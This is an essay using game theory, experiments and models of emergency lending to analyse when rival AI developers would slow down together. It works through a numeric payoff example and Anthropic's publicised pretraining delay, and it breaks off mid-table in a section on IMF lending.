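# Pledges, compensation and liability as ways to get AI developers to slow down together

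## The choice each developer faces and the point at which it slows

Companies at the frontier of AI increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. If each generation speeds up research on its successor, progress can compound, and it may outrun the methods for keeping AI systems under control. These developers could slow down, or pause for a while, so that safety research can catch up. But slowing is expensive, and it hurts a developer most when its rivals continue at full speed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

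A company can hold that view sincerely and still never slow, because it never becomes sure enough that the others will slow too. How dangerous self-accelerating progress has to look before developers act depends partly on the danger itself and partly on what each developer expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can help separate these two factors. Economists developed the relevant tools to study investors, currency speculators and bank depositors. How well the tools extend to AI developers depends mostly on the payoffs.

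### Four outcomes and their costs

Take two developers, A and B. Each either slows, which includes a temporary pause, or races, which means continuing at full speed. Write θ (theta) for the loss each suffers if self-accelerating progress runs on unchecked. Three more quantities are needed:

- the cost of delay, *d*: what a developer loses when everyone slows;
- the gain from racing alone, *g*: what a developer gains by racing while its rival slows;
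- the cost of slowing alone, *c*: what a developer loses by slowing while its rival races.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets −d, B gets −d | A gets −θ − c, B gets −θ + g |
| **A races** | A gets −θ + g, B gets −θ − c | A gets −θ, B gets −θ |

As a running example, let d = 2, g = 3 and c = 5. These numbers are invented, and the unit is arbitrary as long as θ is in the same unit.

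The boldest thing in the table is that θ appears in full wherever even one developer races. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, build their model of two competing AI firms the same way. The risk of disaster there depends only on the most advanced technology, so a firm that stops alone does not end it. Incentives in their model also flip as the risk grows. At low risk a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, and at high risk it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops. (Stopping is irreversible in their model, which is harsher than a pause.)

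In the calibrated model of three labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk somewhat, unlike in the table, where slowing alone has no safety benefit. The model takes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe under racing as a scenario input, and a common rule on research speed cuts it to about 4 percent. When only one lab adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow part of the way, and the industry gets part of that reduction.

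### If both developers knew the danger exactly

If B slows, A gets −d by slowing and −θ + g by racing, so slowing is better by θ − d − g. In the example this difference is θ − 5, so slowing is better once the danger, θ, exceeds 5. If B races, slowing adds c to A's losses, so racing is better by c, which is 5 in the example, at every level of danger.

Below a danger of 5, both developers race whatever they expect of each other. Above 5, there are two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), which neither developer would gain by leaving on its own. A developer would do worse by racing while the other slows, and would lose 5 more by slowing while the other races. Both outcomes are as stable at a danger of 80 as at a danger of 8. Knowing the payoffs is therefore not enough to predict which outcome will occur, or when developers would start to slow.

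### Private evidence and even odds

Real developers do not know θ. Each has an acceleration signal, which is its own imperfect evidence of how dangerous self-accelerating progress has become. Much of that evidence is internal to the company. Anthropic has written that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes data from within the developers. Its own data were rough. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. A rival would have different data with different errors.

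Suppose that each developer slows when its signal is above some threshold and races when it is below. A developer whose signal falls exactly on the threshold cannot tell whether its rival's signal is higher or lower, because both signals are noisy. It therefore gives even odds to the rival's signal being above the threshold, in which case the rival slows. More accurate signals do not change these odds. Even if both developers knew θ almost exactly, the one on the threshold still could not tell which side its rival was on.

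The threshold follows from this. Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows.

1. If the rival slows, the gain from slowing rather than racing is −d − (−θ + g) = θ − d − g.
2. If the rival races, the gain is (−θ − c) − (−θ) = −c.
3. The expected gain is p(θ − d − g) − (1 − p)c.
4. At the threshold p = ½, and the developer must be indifferent, since it slows just above that point and races just below. Setting the expected gain to zero gives θ − d − g − c = 0.

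So **θ\* = d + g + c**, which is 10 in the example. As a check, a developer at 10 averages −8.5 whether it slows (−2 or −15 with equal chances) or races (−7 or −10 with equal chances).

Step 3 also shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will slow before slowing is the better choice. The required probability is c/(θ − d − g + c), which is 5/θ with these values. A developer must be 83 percent sure at a danger of 6, 63 percent at 8, 50 percent at 10 and 25 percent at 20.

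Two developers who both see a danger of about 8 still fail to slow together because of a chain of reasoning that starts at 5, below which racing is best whatever the rival does. Suppose the two signals typically differ by about one unit (a standard deviation of one), and treat each developer's signal as its best estimate of the danger. A developer with a signal of 5.5 needs to be 91 percent sure that its rival will slow. But there is about a 31 percent chance that the rival's signal is below 5, in which case the rival will certainly race, so the developer at 5.5 races too. The same calculation rules out slowing at every signal up to about 6.0. Once both developers understand that nobody slows below 6.0, slowing stops making sense up to about 6.7, and further rounds of this reasoning push the limit to 7.2, 7.6 and 7.9. The steps shrink and the limit settles at 10, where the confidence a developer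 needs has fallen to the 50 percent it has.

### Why somebody must be willing to slow alone

That argument pushes up from below. To pin the threshold at 10, a matching argument has to push down from above, and the payoff table as written does not supply one. Slowing alone costs 5 more than racing at every θ, however large, so "everyone always races" remains stable. The missing ingredient is an assumption: at some extreme level of danger, a developer would slow even if it were certain that its rival would race. Game theorists call this limit dominance. (Goldstein and Pauzner had to add an assumption of the same kind for depositors in their model of bank runs.)

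Suppose the extreme level is 50. A developer with a signal just under 50 thinks there is a nearly even chance that its rival's signal is above 50 and that the rival is therefore slowing. It needs at most about 10 percent confidence that its rival is slowing, so it slows too. Slowing then becomes the right choice at a slightly lower signal, and repeating this reasoning lowers the threshold to 10. The threshold would be the same if the extreme level were 30 or 300. Each developer only has to accept that its rival would slow at 50, even if no one thinks a danger of 50 is likely.

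Gan's result makes the assumption easier to believe. If one developer slowing alone removes a tenth of the danger for both, slowing alone is worth 0.1θ − 5, which is positive once θ exceeds 50. If the rival also slows, the gain from slowing is 0.9θ − 5. These two gains add up to θ − 10, so the threshold does not move, although the level below which racing is best whatever the rival does rises from 5 to about 5.6. But a developer convinced that its own restraint could never make any difference would have no level of danger at which slowing alone was worthwhile, and for such developers the theory does not rule out racing at any level of danger.

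### The ranges cut at 2, 5 and 10

| Danger θ | What would be best for the pair | What each developer prefers | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Racing | To race | Both race |
| 2 to 5 | Slowing | To race, even if the rival slows | Both race |
| 5 to 10 | Slowing | To slow, if sure of the rival | Both race |
| Above 10 | Slowing | To slow, even at even odds | Both slow |

Below 2, a joint slowdown costs more than the danger it removes, and nobody should want one.

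At a danger of 4, both developers would gain from slowing together, since each would lose 2 instead of 4. But a developer that raced while its rival slowed would lose only 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied that name to the whole situation in July 2026, after staff at several leading labs had signed a petition saying that no lab could slow alone. In this example, the name fits only when the danger is between 2 and 5. Within that range, reassuring a developer about its rival doesn't help, because even a developer certain that its rival would slow would still race.

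At a danger of 8, a developer loses 5 if it races while its rival slows, but only 2 if both slow. Each developer would therefore prefer to slow if it could count on the other to do the same. Neither can, so both race and each loses 8. Anthropic's conditional statement describes a developer in this position or a worse one. So do remarks that Fudenberg and Koh quote from January 2026, in which the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both favored a pause if every competitor joined.

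Such remarks are weak evidence, because a developer at 4 has reason to make them too. It will race either way, but it loses 3 less if its rival slows. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, discuss this problem for two investors who can talk before they choose. If each investor gains when the other invests, whatever it does itself, there is no equilibrium in which both report their signals truthfully and reach the efficient result, though talk may still reveal some information.

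*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar analysis for rival states considering a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It separates the level of danger at which a state would pause alongside its rival from the level at which it would pause alone. Racing is the only stable outcome below both levels, a range the paper calls Preemption, and pausing is the only stable outcome above both, in Safe Harmony. Both outcomes are stable in the range between, called Trust, and the result there depends on diplomacy and signaling. In the running example, Trust would extend from 5 to the extreme level of 50, and private signals divide that range at 10.

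### Global games

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) introduced this approach in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. In what they called a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes the draw with some error. They proved that in games with two players and two actions, as the errors shrink to zero, players who repeatedly rule out inferior strategies end up at the risk-dominant outcome. When the players are identical, this means each takes the action that is best if the other is equally likely to take either action.

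Their example concerned two investors. Investing pays θ if the other invests too and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays nothing. If both know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are stable outcomes. If each sees only a private signal of θ, each invests when the signal is above ½ and stays out when it is below. Levin (2006), in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, gives the general method for two identical players, which is to average the gain from acting over the rival's two choices and find the θ at which that average is zero. The derivation of θ\* above applies the same method to AI developers.

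Economists wanted the method to give a single prediction that changes with the payoffs. Morris and Shin survey its use on debt pricing, currency crises and bank runs, where older models allowed for both calm and panic without predicting which would occur. In the AI example, lowering d, g or c by one unit lowers θ\* by one unit. If c fell from 5 to 2, the threshold would fall from 10 to 7, and two developers facing a danger of 8 would slow. However, cutting c can never bring the threshold below 5, because c plays no part in the prisoner's dilemma beneath that point. Only reducing d or g can lower it further.

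A single outcome is not necessarily a good one. The investors would do best to invest whenever θ is above 0, but they hold back until it reaches ½. Similarly, the developers would do best to slow from 2 upward, but they wait until 10.

### Unequal developers, repeated choices and shared evidence

The formula assumes two identical developers. For unequal pairs, according to Yildiz's *Global Games*, the joint action is risk dominant if the levels of confidence the two players need in each other add up to less than one. Suppose A is as before and B, perhaps because it has a lead to protect, would lose 8 by slowing alone. A then needs confidence of 5/θ and B needs 8/(θ + 3). These add up to one at a danger of about 11.3, which becomes the threshold for both. A now waits for a greater danger before slowing too, although its own payoffs haven't changed. Inequality can also do more harm than this,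 as Roussel and colleagues find in a fourth world, Subversion, where a cautious frontrunner pauses and a laggard races to overtake it.

With more than two developers, a developer at the threshold replaces the even odds with a belief that every share of the others, from none to all, is equally likely to act. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that a single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, with any number of players and actions. That outcome may depend on the exact distribution of the errors, which nobody knows for AI developers.

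The assumption that both developers choose once, at the same moment, is further from reality. Developers watch each other and adjust, which a one-shot model cannot capture. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often they chose the unsafe option. The best predictor of a player's choice was what the opponent had just done, though this finding comes from exploratory analysis. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is a loose guide to situations where the danger is shared.

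*Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (2026) models players who can take a risky action in the first stage or wait until the second. The less they discount the later payoff, the narrower the range of signals that leads them to act in the first stage. If slowing down first is the risky action for an AI developer, the option to wait and see what rivals do would lead fewer developers to slow down early.

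Models differ on whether developers slow down above or below the danger threshold. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two AI firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level, they pause as long as their capabilities are not too far above what safety research can handle, and race once the gap is larger. The simple model predicts the opposite, with developers racing at low danger and slowing at high danger, because it assumes that slowing becomes more attractive as danger rises. That assumption may not hold for a firm that thinks the gap has grown too wide to close.

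Last, the signal errors have to be small, both in themselves and relative to the error in what everybody already knows. The even odds at the threshold depend on the developers having no good shared information about where θ lies. In the investment example, Morris and Shin give the players a public estimate with standard deviation τ and private signals with error σ. A single outcome is guaranteed if σ²/τ⁴ is at most 2π, so if τ halves, σ may have to shrink to a quarter of its size to keep the guarantee. Yildiz shows that when the two errors shrink together in certain proportions, the cutoff can fall anywhere in the contested range, depending on the public estimate.

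Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list among the criticisms of the global-games approach that market prices are public and can bring back multiple stable outcomes. For AI developers, a benchmark result or a widely reported accident could have the same effect. After a sufficiently clear public warning, there could again be two stable outcomes at a danger of 8, one where both developers slow and one where both race, and the even-odds argument would no longer determine which occurs.

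## Finding out what keeps developers racing

An outside observer can't tell whether developers are racing at a danger of 4 or 8. But a believable promise from the rival would end the race only at a danger of 8, so anyone designing a measure needs to know beforehand why a developer is racing.

| Why the developer races | Running example | What could change its choice |
|---|---|---|
| It fears slowing alone | Danger of 8 | Assurance that the rival will slow, or a smaller c |
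| Racing alone tempts it | Danger of 4 | A smaller g, or a cost attached to racing |
| It doubts the danger | Danger of 8, which it takes to be 1 | Evidence |

Removing one obstacle can reveal another. Suppose a measure cuts g from 3 to 1. At a danger of 4, a developer that is sure its rival will slow now does better by slowing too, since it loses 2 instead of 3. But slowing alone still leaves it 5 worse off, so it has to be 83 percent sure that its rival will slow. The danger threshold has fallen only from 10 to 8, so at a danger of 4 the measure works only if something else gives the developer that confidence.

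A developer that puts the danger at 1 would turn down even a guaranteed joint slowdown, because it expects to lose 2 to avoid a loss of 1. A large enough payment or penalty could still get it to comply, but only evidence of a greater danger would make it want the agreement. A rival that puts the danger at 8 needs to be 63 percent sure that the first developer will slow down too, and the first developer's doubt gives it little reason to expect that.

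Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make a similar distinction between temptation and fear in a race between two countries. Countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. In this model both countries perceive the same risk, so it doesn't cover the case where one is unconvinced.

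A developer's attitude to inspection might help distinguish the cases, which its statements about pausing don't do well. At a danger of 4, a developer gains by secretly racing while its rival slows, so it benefits from a loophole in the agreement. At a danger of 8, it would lose by doing this. A developer that wants strict checks on its rivals and loose ones on itself is probably in the danger-4 case.

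### How a lead changes the obstacle

Roussel and colleagues put formulas behind their two moratorium thresholds. A state that races has a better chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for everyone. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely. They measure the cost of losing control, C, in multiples of the value of a safe win. The levels of C above which a state pauses are:

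- if the rival also pauses: W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1
- if the rival races: sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all), and q is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, s, is 0.85. The boost from racing, B, equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable.

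For evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9, and the range between them is called Trust. Cutting W to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. So sharing the winnings makes a pause easier to reach, even if neither state trusts the other more than before.

If the frontrunner has a large lead, with a 90 percent chance of winning, it will pause alone once C passes about 1.0, because it has little to gain from extra speed. The laggard will not pause until C reaches about 3.7, even if the frontrunner pauses. Between those values, reassurance makes no difference, because the frontrunner doesn't need it and the laggard would race anyway. Cutting W to 0.7 would help here too, by lowering the laggard's threshold to about 2.3.

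These thresholds depend on how harmful states think a loss of control would be, which nobody has measured. Roussel and colleagues use open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes as evidence that this perceived harm is rising. That evidence supports a rise, but it cannot show whether the harm a state perceives is above or below 1.6, and it is even less informative about companies.

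### What monitoring and trust change

States in that model choose once, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model two firms watch each other and decide when to stop. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

A firm considering one more step compares how fast the step would raise its profits with how likely disaster is in the meantime. Once the rate of disaster exceeds the rate of profit growth, the firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

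If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race ends at or before the point where the two rates cross, without either firm having to promise anything. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then have no reason to go on.

Slow news weakens this result, because a firm that stops first is exposed until its rival finds out. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked examples, disaster comes after one unit of time on average if the race continues, and firms discount future profits at 10 percent per unit. Racing forever can sustain itself in this example only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units to arrive on average. The firms tolerate long delays because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much to them as a race to the end. Even when news is fast enough to prevent endless racing, the firms may pass the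 crossing point because each would like the other to stop first. The expected overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

Doubts about the rival do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival may be of a type that never stops, and gives only an 8 percent chance to the rival being rational. With the same numbers as before, the outcome depends on how long news of a stop takes on average:

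| Average delay in news | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | Rational firms may stop together at once, or race forever |
| About 0.56 to 2.3 units | Both always race until disaster |
| Less than about 0.56 units | Stopping first can pay, and certain racing is no longer stable |

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped at first makes things worse, because a firm loses less by waiting. A firm that would have stopped at an agreed moment can instead carry on briefly, check that the rival has stopped, and then follow. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. Only when news is faster still is a firm better off stopping first and counting on a rational rival to follow. Even with instant news, a firm will stop first only if it thinks there is at least about a 5 percent chance that its rival is rational.

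Those percentages are low because the payoffs are so lopsided, and they don't show how much trust real developers need. The pattern matters more than the figures. If developers barely trust each other, adding monitoring that is only moderately fast could undo a joint slowdown that would otherwise have held.

A developer that never stops racing need not be irrational, because one that sincerely thought the danger was small would behave the same way. Evidence that convinced such a developer of the danger would therefore also reassure its rivals, who would have more reason to expect it to slow down if they did.

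### What the public record says about costs

Placing a real developer in the first table requires rough estimates of d, g and c. Anthropic's recent delay is one of the few public cases to work from. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that AI development must slow down but that a full stop or pause was infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, by at least six weeks for its next model, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

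*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay very substantial. He argues that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is half of a typical lead, and c would be large.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a very different impression of the same delay. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

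If continued research makes up most of the time Anthropic lost, it should also protect most of the company's lead. Slowing down alone could then have shortened that lead by anything from a few days to six weeks, a more than tenfold range for a single well-publicized decision. The three days of delay also don't fully measure the safety benefit, since the stated purpose was to make one model safer and more secure.

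A measure's length is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Lifland estimates that this wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For waits of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively, which Lifland describes as medians of wide distributions.

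The delay also fits poorly with the payoff table, in which a developer that slows alone only loses c. Anthropic slowed without asking its rivals to do the same. Either the loss was small, or the company gains something from slowing that the table omits, such as a safer product or a better reputation. Amodei argues that responsible practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. We can't tell from this how the company would act if slowing alone put its whole lead at risk.

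Leads are hard to observe too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any further training. OpenAI had published its own the month before. Labs rarely share such data. With comparable records from two developers, an outsider could estimate how many months one trails the other. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so a developer could be ahead in pretraining and behind in reinforcement learning.

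Even if a developer's lead were known exactly, it would be measured in time, while g and c are what the developer gains or loses when its lead changes. Converting time into gains or losses requires guessing future profits, and estimating d requires guessing what everyone loses when the whole industry slows. If all three estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, d would lie between 1 and 4, g between 1.5 and 6, and c between 2.5 and 10. The level of danger below which racing alone is tempting (d + g) could then be anywhere from 2.5 to 10, and θ\* anywhere from 5 to 20. At a danger of 8, a developer might be tempted to race alone, afraid of slowing alone, or already slowing. Real estimates are likely to be rougher. A measure that both lowers g and offers assurance is therefore a safer choice than one that relies on a single diagnosis.

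### Do people use thresholds?

The theory also assumes that people who must guess what others will do act above some cutoff and hold back below it. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested this on students in Frankfurt and Barcelona in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), reports 25 sessions of 15 people each, with 345 participants.

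Each person made 10 choices in each of 16 rounds. A safe option paid 20 or 50 points. A risky option paid between 10 and 90 points if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The higher the amount, the fewer people had to choose it. When the amount was 50, the risky option required 5 of the 15 people in some sessions and 8 in others. In about half the sessions, everyone saw the exact amount. In the rest, each person saw a private estimate that could be off by up to 10 points.

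For AI developers, the risky option corresponds to slowing, which is worthwhile only if others join, and the amount corresponds to the danger. Among first-time participants, 92 percent of strategies were consistent with a sensible threshold. In the last four rounds, at least 13 of the 15 people in every session used one. The table gives the results for private signals. The observed threshold is the lowest amount at which the risky option tended to succeed.

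| Safe payoff | People needed at 50 | Best threshold for the group | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 32.4 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 61.0 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 8 | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 |

In three of the four cases, people cooperated sooner than the theory predicts. The observed thresholds lie between 26 and 111 percent of the way from the group's best threshold to the predicted one. In the running example, slowing together first becomes stable at 5 and the predicted threshold is 10, so the same percentages would put the actual threshold between 6.3 and 10.5. This conversion is rough, and the two cases with the lower hurdle had only two sessions each.

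The differences between rows are more useful to anyone who wants to move a threshold by changing payoffs. Raising the safe payoff from 20 to 50 should have raised the threshold by 28.6 points with the lower hurdle and 24.2 with the higher one. It rose by 23.4 and 10.6, and the second rise was less than half the predicted amount. If developers respond similarly, the formula for θ\* will show the direction in which a measure moves the threshold but may overstate the size of the change.

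Public information did less harm than it could have in theory. When everyone knew the exact amount, groups could have settled on many different thresholds, but they quickly coordinated on ones about 2.5 points lower than with private signals. This is mildly good news for public warnings about AI.

High stakes may have the opposite effect. In *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, Heinemann reports a session with private signals that paid one euro per point for one randomly chosen decision in each stage. With the safe payoff at 20, the threshold was about 56, compared with 42 to 44 in ordinary sessions. One session is weak evidence, but people with more to lose seem to have been less willing to rely on each other, and developers have far more to lose than students do.

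Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, found that when payoffs differ between players, the theory's joint prediction does worse than a simpler rule, in which each player treats every level of participation by the others as equally likely and chooses accordingly. For the unequal pair whose shared threshold was about 11.3 (A with c = 5, B with c = 8), the simpler rule predicts that A slows at 10 and B at 13. If the danger is between those values, A would slow alone and bear the full cost.

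The students never faced the temptation that developers face between 2 and 5. Their safe option paid the same whatever the others did, so nobody gained by holding back while the rest went ahead. The results are therefore evidence about the fear of being the only one to slow down, but not about g.

### An experiment with a reason to cheat

Fernández Domingos and Han designed their AI-race experiment to tempt players into unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further one. The player in front won 100 points, or both players split the prize if they tied. A winner or tied player could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk (10,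 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development.

Neither preregistered hypothesis held up. Raising the maximum risk made little difference to players' choices, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict what they chose. The design may partly explain the first result. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice in a nine-round race wins the whole prize instead of half. That choice carries a setback risk of about 7 percent when the maximum is 60 and 10 percent when the maximum is 90, so the higher maximum gives a player little extra reason to stay safe.

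The exploratory regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. For players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had played unsafe. This association held across versions of the analysis.

The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, a player's odds of playing unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe themselves, the relationship with race position was significantly different, and the estimates suggest slightly higher odds of playing unsafe for those further ahead.

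If players were really responding to each other's last move, visible restraint by one developer might help even where a developer gains by racing alone. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the regressions as cause and effect, because each player's choice depends on the whole history of the race, not only on the previous round. A direct test would have to vary the opponent's moves at random.

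## What models of emergency lending show about moving a threshold

At a danger of 8, both developers in the running example would rather slow together, but both race because neither can count on the other to slow. Banks can fail in a similar way. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so a depositor who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw too, even if the bank's loans are sound. Central banks lend to banks in this position, and economists have used global games to work out how far this lending moves the point at which a run begins. Their models cover banks and countries, not AI developers.

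### A solvent bank that fails

*Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort* (Rochet and Vives, 2004) models a single bank whose depositors are large investment funds. The bank keeps some cash and lends out the rest. Before the loans return R per unit, each fund's manager gets a private, slightly wrong estimate of R and decides whether to withdraw. Withdrawing hurts a manager's reputation because it means admitting to a bad investment, but staying in a bank that fails is worse. Each manager therefore withdraws if the chance of failure is above γ (gamma), which is the reputational loss from withdrawing divided by the benefit of having made the right call.

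If withdrawals exceed the bank's cash, it has to sell loans quickly, and buyers pay only 1/(1 + λ) of what the loans are worth, where λ (lambda) is the fire-sale premium. Rochet and Vives explain this premium mainly by the buyers' fear of getting the bank's worst loans.

Take a bank that owes depositors 100, holds 20 in cash and has lent out 100. Let λ be 0.25, so that buyers pay 80 percent of a loan's value, and let γ be 0.4. (These numbers are invented too.) Two limits follow directly:

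- Below R = 0.8, the bank fails even if nobody withdraws, because its loans and cash are worth less than 100. This is the solvency cut-off, Rs.
- Above R = 1.0, the bank survives even if everybody withdraws.

Between 0.8 and 1.0, the bank's fate depends on how many managers withdraw. If everyone knew R exactly, a run and a calm would both be stable anywhere in that range. With private estimates that are nearly exact, there is a single failure cut-off, R\*:

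1. As in other global games with many players, a manager exactly on the threshold regards every share of withdrawals as equally likely.
2. That manager is indifferent when the chance of failure is 40 percent. So a bank at the cut-off must be one that fails if more than 60 percent of the money leaves.
3. If 60 leaves, the bank pays 20 from cash and has to raise 40 by selling loans worth 50.
4. It still owes 40 to the depositors who stayed, so its loans must be worth 90 in total. R\* is therefore 0.9.

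The general formula is **R\* = Rs[1 + λ(1 − γ − m)/(1 − m)]**, where *m* is cash as a share of deposits and is less than 1 − γ. Banks whose loans return between 0.8 and 0.9 fail even though they are solvent.

A regulator could close this gap by requiring the bank to hold 60 percent of its deposits in cash, but the bank could then lend only 60 instead of 100. Rochet and Vives think relying on such a rule alone usually costs too much.

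The other remedy is for a central bank to offer unlimited loans to any solvent bank at an interest rate *r* below λ. The bank then borrows what it needs instead of selling loans, and *r* replaces λ in the formula. The gap shrinks in proportion to the rate, so a rate of 12.5 percent, half the fire-sale premium, closes half of it by lowering the failure cut-off from 0.9 to 0.85. A rate of 5 percent lowers the cut-off to 0.82, and the gap closes fully only as the rate approaches zero. This part of the result contradicts Walter Bagehot, whose classic Victorian doctrine of emergency lending called for central banks to charge a penalty rate. Rochet and Vives note that penalty rates exist to discourage misuse, which their calculation leaves out.

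Cheap loans also make the outcome easier to predict. Only one outcome is possible if private estimates are precise enough, and the precision needed is proportional to the square of the premium λ, so halving λ cuts it to a quarter. An exact public announcement makes the outcome harder to predict, and could start a run on a bank that would otherwise have survived. Rochet and Vives suggest this may be why central bankers make vague statements.

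All this assumes that the central bank can tell which banks are solvent. If it sees R only roughly, some of its loans will go to insolvent banks, and taxpayers may lose money.

Easy rescue can also make bankers careless, a problem called moral hazard. Rochet and Vives add this to their model by letting the bank's manager choose whether to work at improving the loans. Nobody can observe this work, and the manager cares only about keeping the bank open, so the threat of early closure is the only discipline. To give the manager enough reason to work, the authorities must close the bank when its return falls below a certain level, which may differ from the solvency cut-off.

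Suppose that return is 0.84. The central bank should then rescue banks down to 0.84, and regulators should close those between 0.80 and 0.84 even though they are solvent. If that return is 0.76 instead, banks between 0.76 and 0.80 should stay open even though they are insolvent. Keeping them open loses money, which has to come from taxes or insurance premiums. Without emergency lending, runs close more banks than discipline requires. But a central bank that doesn't bind itself beforehand will rescue too many.

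### A lender with limited funds

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble, but its funds are limited, and its loans often cover only part of what a country would need if every foreign creditor left. Officials hope that a limited loan will persuade private creditors to stay, which is called the catalytic effect. Earlier models gave little support to this hope, because in them a loan that covered only part of the need could not rule out a run by creditors.

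*International Lending of Last Resort and Moral Hazard* (Corsetti, Guimaraes and Roubini, 2003) shows how a partial loan can work. In the model, a country has short-term foreign debt D, reserves M and investments that return R. Fund managers decide whether to renew their loans, and the IMF decides at the same time whether to lend up to L. Managers and the IMF each see a private estimate of R. The IMF wants to lend to countries that are short of cash, but not to ones that won't repay.

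Four conditions determine the outcome. In them, κ (kappa) is the loss from ending investments early, similar to the earlier λ, and x is the share of managers who withdraw at the relevant cut-off.

1. Without an IMF loan, the country defaults below R₀ = Rs[1 + κ(xD − M)/(D − M)].
2. With the loan, it defaults below R₁ = Rs[1 + κ(xD − M − L)/(D − M)], which is lower.
3. The IMF lends if, on its own estimate, the chance of default despite the loan is small enough.
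4. A manager on the threshold puts the chance of default at exactly γ. That chance combines returns below R₁, where the country defaults anyway, with returns between R₁ and R₀ where the IMF decides not to lend.

Both the size of L and the quality of the IMF's information matter. To see how much, give the country the same figures as the bank: debts of 100, reserves of 20, investments of 100, κ of 0.25 and γ of 0.4. In the simulations of Corsetti and colleagues, the IMF gains 2 from a loan to a country that survives and loses 10 if the country defaults, so it lends only when the chance of default is at most one in six. If all the estimates are nearly exact, the conditions give these default cut-offs:

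| The IMF's information | IMF can lend 0 | IMF can lend 20 | IMF can lend 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better than the managers' | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Much worse than the managers' | 0.90 | 0.892 | 0.883 |

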